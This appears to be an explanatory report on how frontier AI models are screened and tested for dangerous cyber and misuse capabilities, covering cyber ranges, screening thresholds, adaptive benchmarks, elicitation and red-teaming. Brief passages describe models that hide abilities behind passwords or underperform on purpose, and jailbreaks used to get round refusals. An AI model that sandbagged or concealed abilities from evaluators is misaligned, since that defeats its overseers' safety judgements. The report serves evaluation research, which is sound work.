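UK AISI's results from early 2026 show what a pipeline can do when the right test already exists. "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an agent tries to attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the range as having about 20 computers in four separate sections of a company network. The agent starts with no passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it controls the network.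 The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Partial progress counts, so scores on the range can differ even among models that never finish. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, the next Anthropic model tested, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the whole attack. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

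| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | – |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 come from different dates. Digital Today repeats the figure of two successes from UK AISI's first account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to on 30 April. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports three.

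Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and UK AISI published its findings six days later, soon enough to inform organisations that had to defend their networks. The six days measure how soon the public could read the results, not how long the assessment took. UK AISI describes the work as pre-deployment testing, so it had access before the model's release and presumably did much of the testing before the announcement.

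Early access would probably have been valuable because the tests could take a long time to run. Ten attempts that each used the full budget would consume a billion tokens, which would take about 17 hours at a cap of 1 million tokens a minute. Extra machines cannot shorten an individual attempt because its steps have to happen in order. UK AISI also ran its capture-the-flag suite and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

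UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and ran both ranges again. This version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. With only ten attempts per range, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes roughly one time in four, but the first completions of "Cooling Tower" make a real improvement more likely. An evaluator that had to rebuild its tests for each version might have tested only the first version and missed any improvement.

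Before Mythos arrived, people had to design the network, plant weaknesses in it, check that an attacker could get through and define the 32 steps for scoring. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, a news article, says that UK AISI built this range with the security company SpecterOps. UK AISI also needed an estimate of human working time, a scaffold, isolated computers, a budget for very long runs and an agreement with Anthropic. It had tracked AI cyber abilities since 2023 and had already tested seven models on its two ranges, which gave it a baseline for judging Mythos. Part of that baseline was thin because several older models had only five attempts at the full budget.

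UK AISI could use the prepared range to answer only the question it had built the range for. Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The best models were now completing the attack, so UK AISI also needed harder tests to tell them apart. In May 2026 it was still developing new ranges with active defences.

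## Can a few quick tests show whether a new model needs deeper testing?

Evaluators try to save their slowest and most expensive tests for the models that need them. They give every new model a quick, mostly automated screening test, and test further only if the result is worrying or surprising.

Using quick tests to decide which models need deeper testing saves a lot of work when most new models are only slightly better than their predecessors. But it assumes that a model that scores low on a quick test would also do badly on a slow one. The AI Security Institute describes how far this is true as a key open question.

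### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a detailed example of screening. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

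Before release, every model that the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of abilities that serve as proxies for dangerous ones. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. It can also conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

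Deep dives also help OpenAI check the quick tests. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Automated tests can keep up with that pace, and experts check that the tests still measure the right things.

The group weighs the indicative thresholds alongside other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, rather than applying them automatically. This probably makes the process safer but harder for an outsider to check, because the group could treat two models with the same scores differently.

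The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting it, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels that November, when it rated a specialised security model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

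After a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It announced this on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, and it paused some of its work. On 1 September, after further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The early warning meant that OpenAI could take precautions during the 25 days between the two announcements.

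Astra was a fairly easy case, though, because its results showed a large advance. OpenAI also relied on expert judgement, so we can't tell whether the automated scores would have been enough on their own. Screening is much harder for a model that looks ordinary on most tests but is dangerous in one respect.

### Watching a model during training

A developer can start screening before a model is finished. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers let a model skip the assessment if its training uses less than a set amount of computation. These developers make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

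For larger models, developers may track what the Forum calls leading indicators, which are quick measurements repeated during training. One is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text; lower values mean better predictions. A team can measure perplexity on scientific writing before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks, then add benchmark scores later. It compares the results with those of earlier models at a similar stage. If the results depart sharply from the usual pattern, the team investigates, and the developer may tighten security for the rest of the training. An unexpectedly poor result also deserves attention, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

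The main benefit is that evaluators get more notice, so they can engage experts and reserve computers before the final version exists, and perhaps start building a test for an ability they did not expect. But the Forum warns that extrapolating from an early version to the finished model is hard, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain will mean in the real world. A few developers have begun to build dashboards that show the indicators in real time, but this is not established practice.

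### How many questions are enough?

Developers can also save time by starting with part of a benchmark and running the rest only if the first results come close to a level of concern. How small that part can be depends on how much error the evaluator can accept. If a model would answer a share *p* of all similar questions correctly, and the evaluator asks *n* of them at random, the typical error from chance is

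sampling error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true score is 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.6 with 1,000, so ten times as many questions make the result only about three times as precise. The measured score will fall within two standard errors of the true one about 95 per cent of the time. A small test can therefore detect a large jump in ability, but not a modest one. The problem is worse for agents because tasks are few and expensive. With 50 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is about 7 points.

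Evaluators have to allow for this when they decide which scores should trigger deeper testing. Suppose specialists consider a true score of 60 per cent dangerous. If evaluators flag only models that score at least 60 per cent on a 100-question test, they will miss a model exactly at the dangerous level about half the time. If they lower the threshold to 50 per cent, they will miss it only about 2 per cent of the time, but they will also send more harmless models on to slow tests. With 1,000 questions, they could set the threshold at 57 per cent and get roughly the same protection with fewer false alarms.

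### Choosing questions to suit the model

Random questions are wasteful. A strong model will answer the easy ones correctly and a weak model will fail the hard ones, so neither result tells the evaluator much. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, provides a way to choose better questions. Its usual formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. Discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. Evaluators estimate *a* and *b* from earlier models' answers, then use these values to estimate θ for a new model.

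The information a question gives about a model's ability is *a*²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. It is greatest when the question's difficulty matches the model's ability. With *a* = 1, a matched question gives 0.25 units of information, while a question three points too easy on the difficulty scale, which the model would get right 95 per cent of the time, gives only about 0.045. It would take roughly 550 of these easy questions to measure the model as precisely as 100 matched ones.

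An evaluator doesn't know a new model's ability in advance, but can choose suitable questions as the test proceeds. The software starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, θ, gives the model the question that is most informative at that estimate, marks the answer and updates the estimate. It repeats this until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

An earlier method, tinyBenchmarks (2024), used item response theory to make short tests with a fixed set of questions. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) instead varied the questions by model. They used the results of 102 language models on six public benchmarks to estimate how difficult each question was and how well it separated stronger models from weaker ones. They then tested six other models, using 61 to 94 checkpoints saved during each one's training.

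To check whether a short test measured a real ability, researchers used its result to predict the model's rank on another benchmark for the same ability. The table shows the average error of these predictions, in places.

| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, ordinary score | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

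Fifty well-chosen questions did slightly better than 500 random ones. With 100 questions per benchmark, tinyBenchmarks' predicted ranks were off by 9.8 places, much closer to Fluid Benchmarking's result than to that of random choice. But its scores fluctuated about five times as much as Fluid Benchmarking's from one saved version of a model to the next, and more than scores from random questions did. Hofmann and colleagues attribute most of the gain in predicting ranks to item response theory, and most of the gain in stability to adapting the questions.

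Their method also seldom chooses questions with wrong official answers, because these tend to have low discrimination. In one benchmark, a random test of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive test contained 0.01. The number of questions needed for a given precision varied from about 20 to more than 80 during one model's training, so a test of fixed length would sometimes ask too many questions and sometimes too few.

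*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety benchmarks. The rule will probably shorten confidential misuse tests less, because evaluators have too few earlier results to estimate each task's difficulty well. Hofmann and colleagues had results from more than a hundred models, while UK AISI had tested only seven on its two cyber ranges before Claude Mythos Preview.

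### Shorter tests for agents

Agent tests would benefit most from shortening because each run is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on a selection of benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at roughly $800, and the highest cost on a single benchmark at $2,829. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks with past success rates between 30 and 70 per cent. This removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks across the benchmarks studied.

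Ndzomga tested this and other ways of choosing tasks on results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The selection methods did not use results from the agents whose scores were being predicted. In the hardest test for rankings, which used scaffolds absent from the earlier data, the best method still put about 90 per cent of pairs of agents in the right order.

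Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. Ndzomga measured their accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. Even with the best method, R² fell from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.65 for unfamiliar scaffolds and 0.54 for random groups of agents. On one web-navigation benchmark, R² fell below zero for unfamiliar scaffolds, though the ranking was still good.

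A ranking is enough to show that a new model is weaker than one the developer has already judged safe. But a capability threshold for misuse is a fixed level, so the evaluator needs to know the model's actual score. Ndzomga recommends short tests for routine rankings and full benchmarks for the first use of a test, periodic checks and major changes in capability. Major changes carry the greatest misuse risk and are when evaluators most need a reliable result, but short tests would not replace full benchmarks in those cases.

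*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different benchmark. A fixed subset of 40 tasks needed 17 per cent of the usual runs and ranked 24 sets of results in nearly the same order as the full test. Scores differed from those on the full test by 2.3 points on average and by as much as 9.8, which could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The researchers also seem to have chosen the tasks using the same results they checked them against, so errors may be larger for a new model.

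Another approach shortens each run instead of dropping tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent partway through a task and predicts whether it would have succeeded, using the record of the run so far, the reference answers and records from other agents. This could save time even on a single long run, but it could also cut off an agent that would have succeeded later. For a misuse test, it seems safer to stop early only when the agent has clearly succeeded or can no longer succeed.

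### Predicting one score from many others

Evaluators can sometimes estimate a model's score on a specialised test before running it, because models that do well in mathematics and science also tend to do well in programming and other fields. The Forum recommends general benchmarks that correlate strongly with specialised ones, partly so that developers don't have to test every high-risk field exhaustively. Epoch AI's index of ability can serve the same purpose.

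The formula from item response theory can also predict a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of a single question. This makes a small test more useful, because the evaluator knows what result would be surprising. Suppose earlier models' scores on a virology test follow the curve with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 150 on some general index. A new model with an index of 155 should then score about 62 per cent. If the evaluator asks it 100 virology questions, a score of 65 would fit the pattern, but 75 would be more than two and a half standard errors above the prediction, and the evaluator should find out why.

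Predicting scores from cheap tests is less established for agents. *PACE* (2026) tries to do this with a range of tests that don't involve agents, and describes reliable prediction of this kind as a largely unaddressed problem.

General ability can also be a poor predictor of ability in a particular field. A developer can train a model on material from one field and raise its ability there while barely changing its general scores, so a model trained on biological sequences shouldn't qualify for an exemption just because it is small. Even a general model's ability in a high-risk field can differ from what its general scores would predict. The AI Security Institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, which suggests that a single prediction for "cyber" would be too coarse.

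New tools can also change what a model can do without changing the model. The Forum's example is a new type of input or output that helps with laboratory work. A prediction based on older scaffolds may be badly wrong for a new one, as Ndzomga's results show. An attacker may also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, although each would pass a screening test on its own.

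The methods are also weakest for models that are better than any before them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if no earlier model has answered a question correctly, the data can't show how hard it is. All such questions get the same maximum difficulty, and a very strong new model soon reaches them. The test can then show that the model is strong, but not how strong. Regular updates with results from new models help, but the first model beyond the old range must still be tested before those results are available. An evaluator can reduce the danger by doing deeper testing on every model that beats the previous best in a relevant field, whatever its predicted risk.

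### What a miss costs

Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous and that a quick screening test catches nine of them. The tenth gets no deeper testing. If the quick test also flags a fifth of the 90 harmless models, 27 models need the deeper test. If each quick test takes two days and each deeper test takes 20, the work takes 740 days, compared with 2,000 days to give all 100 models the deeper test.

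The evaluator could lower the bar for sending a model to the slow test. If screening then caught 98 per cent of the dangerous models but flagged 40 per cent of the harmless ones, about 46 models would need the slow test and the work would take around 1,100 days. This would add about 380 days and reduce the expected number of dangerous models missed from 1 to 0.2. The extra time is probably worthwhile for a model that could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack. The Forum says developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than doing an unnecessary test. Some developers also decide in advance that a certain rise in scores, or a certain length of time, will trigger a fuller assessment, however far the model seems to be from a threshold.

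If quick tests miss a model that needs deeper testing, the next model can wrongly look safe too, because developers often compare new models with older ones they have judged safe.

These calculations assume that the evaluator knows how many dangerous models the screening test catches, but this is very hard to measure. If only flagged models receive the slow test, the evaluator never discovers the misses, so it would also have to test some of the models that passed. In the first example, 73 models passed and one of them was dangerous. Testing seven of the 73 at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding it.

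The AI Security Institute wants to know both how well quick tests predict the results of slow ones and where they fail to, for instance by passing dangerous models (false negatives). There may be too few dangerous models to answer this directly. To be 95 per cent confident that screening catches at least nine dangerous models in ten, an evaluator would need to try it on about 29 of them without a miss, but Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level.

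Evaluators can compare scores on quick and slow tests across weaker models instead, but the relationship may change near the threshold. The Forum warns that when a model is close to a level of concern, small benchmark gains may correspond to meaningful progress towards that level. OpenAI's periodic deep dives could provide some of the missing evidence, especially if they include models with low screening scores. The Preparedness Framework's chapter on measuring capabilities doesn't specify how often these checks should happen or which models they should include.

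OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a model that was correctly excused from deeper testing at launch may need to be screened again months later with newer tools.

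## How much of elicitation can be prepared before the model arrives?

A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because other prompts, other tools or a larger computing budget might have produced a higher one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well with the prompts in the test, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, asking the model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary is not. An evaluator can prove that a model has a capability by finding one prompt that works, but proving that the model lacks it is much harder because there may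 be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) recommend measuring what a moderate amount of further work could bring out of a model, because thieves or insiders may retrain it and the users of a popular model will try many approaches the evaluator never thought of. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to pass a test by training a model to fail the test's particular tasks.

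Evaluators can list techniques in advance, but they have to try them on a new model to find out which ones suit it. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

### How large the gap can be

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving finished models, including tools, prompts and scaffolds. For each technique, they estimated how much more training computation would have raised scores by the same amount. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. They ran no experiments of their own, and published techniques are presumably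 the ones that worked, so a typical attempt at elicitation may gain less.

METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The model scored 5 per cent before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI's June 2023 release scored 30 per cent in a similar simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38 per cent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

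METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. If so, developers close much of the gap before evaluators receive the model. But METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may exaggerate the first gain, and it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's limited service. The agents' scores also levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, while newer models can benefit from far more.

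### What carries over from the last model

| Method | Ready beforehand | Redone for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A library of prompts | Choice and wording |
| Scaffolds and tools | Code, tools, isolated computers | Tool format, context handling, reasoning settings |
| Repeated attempts | Software and scoring | The runs |
| Larger token budgets | Estimates from human working time | A check that scores have stopped rising |
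| Fine-tuning | Worked examples, training code | The training itself |
| Versions without refusals | An agreement with the developer | The version itself |

Prompting takes the least work of any elicitation method. Evaluators might ask the model to split a task into parts, or tell it the date and how its tools work. They can keep a library of such prompts, but a prompt that helped one model may hinder the next. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, cites an experiment in which software improved a scaffold automatically. On a coding benchmark, the new tools added 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory added 5.6, while the new system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) alone lowered the score by 2.3. The improved scaffold also worked with models from four families. This single experiment suggests that tools and memory carry over better than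 prompts do.

**Scaffold** code can be reused with a new model, but a new tool format can break it, much as a removed setting did when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. Long tasks can also outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. The scaffold then has to delete old material or have the model summarise it (compaction). With reasoning models, the evaluator also has to choose how long the model reasons and whether the scaffold keeps that reasoning from one step to the next. Scaffolds are easy to get wrong. In the GPT-4 experiment, METR found that two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model.

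**Repeated attempts** matter because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model completes a task 10 per cent of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − (0.9)^10 = 65 per cent

Evaluators need the success rate on each task to use this formula, because the average across tasks can mislead. Suppose a model's average success rate over 100 tasks is 10 per cent. If it has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task, it should solve about 65 of them when given ten attempts at each. If it always solves ten tasks and never solves the other 90, it will still solve only ten.

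The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. A hacker usually learns at once whether a stolen password works, while someone with ten versions of a laboratory protocol may need weeks to test each one. Repeated attempts therefore probably increase the danger more in hacking than in biology.

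**Versions without refusals** are necessary because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. METR treats refusals as faults in the test, since a small amount of fine-tuning will probably remove them. An evaluator can agree in advance to receive a version without refusal training or filters, but then has to wait for the developer to make it. Without one, the evaluator has to look for jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals), and some old ones may no longer work.

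### How many tokens are enough?

In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular published results from tests with unusually large token budgets. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8 per cent of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes more tokens than the last, but there was no obvious point at which to stop increasing the budget.

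The average run with the 50-million limit cost about $10, so five attempts at each of UK AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,600. An evaluator with a week's access and a cap on tokens per minute may be limited more by time than by money.

The token budget can change a result enough to affect a decision about safeguards. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do cyber tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time.

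Extra tokens help more in some fields than in others. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical evaluation budgets with larger ones. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On HealthBench, a medical test, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. UK AISI suggests that agents benefit most when they can check their own work, for example by running code. An evaluator who found that a small budget was enough for medical questions could therefore still badly underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

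Evaluators can prepare a first estimate of the token budget from how long a task takes a person. UK AISI found that, on its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent uses millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week. The relationship varies a good deal between tasks and may change as models improve, so evaluators still have to check the estimate on the new model. If the model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, they have not yet measured the most it can do. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, was still improving at 100 million tokens on UK AISI's cyber ranges.

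Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for routine tests and a reasonable estimate of what a cost-conscious attacker would spend. It doesn't represent the worst case well, because a government's hackers might pay far more for one success.

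### Can training bring out a hidden ability?

Fine-tuning may reveal abilities that prompts miss, but an evaluator doesn't normally know what there is to find. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore deliberately hid abilities in models. They trained a capable model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

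For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains less information. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, even some the researchers had locked with a different password. When they had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answering well. This still recovered most of the ability if the examples weren't too poor.

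These results suggest that preparation can help. Experts can write a small set of good examples before the model arrives, and the evaluator can reuse them on every model. The evaluator still has to repeat the training for each model, and an outside evaluator needs either the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or a training service from the developer to do so.

But evaluators may lack good examples where they most need them. When many examples were wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, adding more did not close the gap. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write examples of it. Fine-tuning also doesn't show how much a model would gain from better tools or scaffolding.

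Hiding an ability behind a password may also make it unusually easy to recover. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting and further training easily bring out what such models hide. It concludes that success with an easy model is evidence of weak concealment rather than a strong method, and proposes test models that are harder to unlock. The 2024 experiments therefore show that fine-tuning can undo a simple kind of concealment, but not that it would work on a model that resists the training, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines.

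### A procedure with a stopping rule

METR published its elicitation guidelines in March 2024 as part of a "beta" set of resources, version 0.1. It described the advice as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. In July 2026 the international network of government institutes, NAAIMES (2026), still referred readers to METR's protocol for questions such as scaffold design, along with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. UK AISI spent two months in 2025 standardising its own practice and produced a checklist.

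An evaluator could combine the two approaches like this:

1. **Test the set-up on an older model.** If a familiar model gets an unexpected score, something is probably wrong with the scaffold or the tasks. Then run a small pilot with the new model in the same default scaffold, to get a baseline.
2. **Keep two sets of tasks.** Use the development tasks to improve prompts and tools, and save the test tasks for the final score.
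3. **Read the failures and sort them.** METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, for instance when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. In a "tradeoff", a fix for some tasks may harm others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.
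4. **Stop by a rule.** METR requires evaluators to deal with every spurious failure on the development tasks. They may then stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure, or the five most important ones if new types keep appearing.
5. **Run the test tasks** with a set token budget and number of attempts. Correct any remaining spurious failures, and leave the rest.
6. **Record the work**, including what didn't help.

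The two sets of tasks have to be separate because the best score in a search partly reflects luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 development tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with each prompt. If the chance errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 63 per cent on average, but it should fall back to about 50 per cent on new tasks. METR therefore treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on new ones as a sign that the evaluator may have fitted the scaffold too closely to the development tasks.

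METR's stopping rule may take longer to satisfy than an access window allows, so the evaluator should also set a search budget beforehand, for example three working days and 2 billion tokens. The evaluator should then report whether the rule or the budget ended the search, because the score is a less reliable estimate of the model's limit if the budget ended it.

Most of the first two steps can be done before the model arrives, but reading the model's failures has to wait until it does. Tasks on which the new model does worse than its predecessor are a good place to start. UK AISI finds such declines on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite. Some may reflect a real loss of capability, but an outdated scaffold could produce the same pattern.

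A record of what has been tried shortens the next search for elicitation methods. UK AISI has its researchers report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the same work. METR proposes that evaluators explain every failed test run and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team would then try to prove them wrong.

### The same harness for every model, or a tailored one?

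In September 2026, the AI benchmarking organisation ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness (another word for scaffold) and 99.9 per cent with another. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It doesn't test for misuse, but the difference between the scores shows how much a harness can matter.

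The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The two headline scores also came from runs with different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

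OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its main point.

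A fixed harness is the better choice for comparing models. It is ready on the first day, and a higher score is more likely to come from a better model than from extra work by the evaluator. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

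But someone planning an attack has no reason to use the same harness for every model. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them may underestimate even what an ordinary customer can do. A determined attacker could also build tools for one kind of target.

Tailoring a scaffold to a model doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two developers' own coding products with METR's default scaffolds, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither product seemed to do better than the defaults, even though one default, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

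The two cases are compatible because ARC Prize's Standard harness removed information that OpenAI had trained its models to rely on, while METR's defaults apparently left out nothing as important for its tasks. A general scaffold can be good enough, but the evaluator has to check this for each model.

The evaluator should probably start with the fixed harness, which gives a quick comparison with older models, then try the developer's recommended settings and any improvements from the development tasks. To judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the evaluator should use the highest sound result, and METR likewise advises using the best-performing version. How far to go beyond the developer's settings depends on the attacker in the risk model, since an amateur may have access only to the ordinary product, while a well-funded group can hire engineers.

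Tailoring takes staff time but can make the runs faster. ARC Prize found that where both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster in total and used 49 per cent fewer tokens. METR also drew on advice from the developer for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Such advice can shorten the search for good settings, but it makes the outside assessment less independent.

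### When someone finds more after release

*The Elicitation Game*, another study of models with password-protected abilities, notes that people have sometimes brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release. Better prompts and scaffolds can make this possible, as can cheaper tokens, which let more people afford long runs.

METR recommends adding a safety margin to test results to allow for later improvements in elicitation. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50 per cent on a cyber test. The model scores 35 per cent, and the assessors add a margin of 10 points, so they judge it to be below the threshold. Four months later, someone publishes a scaffold that raises the same model's score to 55 per cent. The original score was correct, but the margin was too small, so the test no longer supports the decision to release the model with its existing safeguards.

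The assessors then have to retest the model with the new scaffold. They should also test other models in use, including those that passed comfortably, because the improvement may work on them too. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so its assessors need to search harder for such improvements before release and allow a larger margin.

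## How far can red-teaming be kept ready or automated?

A red team can choose its next question based on the model's last answer, whereas a fixed test's questions are set in advance. Suppose a test checks whether a model can write a convincing scam message. The model writes a poor one and then offers to sort a list of potential victims by how gullible they seem. The test records a failure, but a red-teamer would follow up on the offer to find out how much the model will help.

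Red-teaming is harder to prepare than a question set because testers can't plan in advance how to follow up on a surprise. How much harder depends on whether testers follow set steps, which the AI Security Institute calls scenario-based probing, or start with only a goal, which it calls goal-based probing.

Specialists can write a scenario months ahead, decide what counts as real help from a model and rehearse the scenario on an older one. Evaluators then put every new model through the same steps, so the results are fairly easy to compare. But a scenario can't reveal a route to harm that its writers left out. Goal-based probing can, though two teams with the same goal may test quite different things, so an apparent difference between two models may only be a difference between the teams. Evaluators can get some of both benefits by turning what they find through goal-based probing into a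 scenario for the next model.

### What to arrange before the model arrives

Arranging for specialists probably takes the longest. An outside virologist or hacker needs a contract, a background check and sometimes a security clearance, and these can easily take longer than a one-week access window. An evaluator therefore needs specialists already on staff or on retainer. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 describes UK AISI's roughly 100 employees as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

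The team also needs accounts that work on the first day and that the developer's abuse monitoring won't suspend. It needs secure storage for the transcripts, since a record of a successful exercise may be dangerous. It needs a grading guide so that two testers who see the same answer rate it the same way. If the team is testing what the model can do rather than how well its safeguards hold, it should ask early for a version without refusals.

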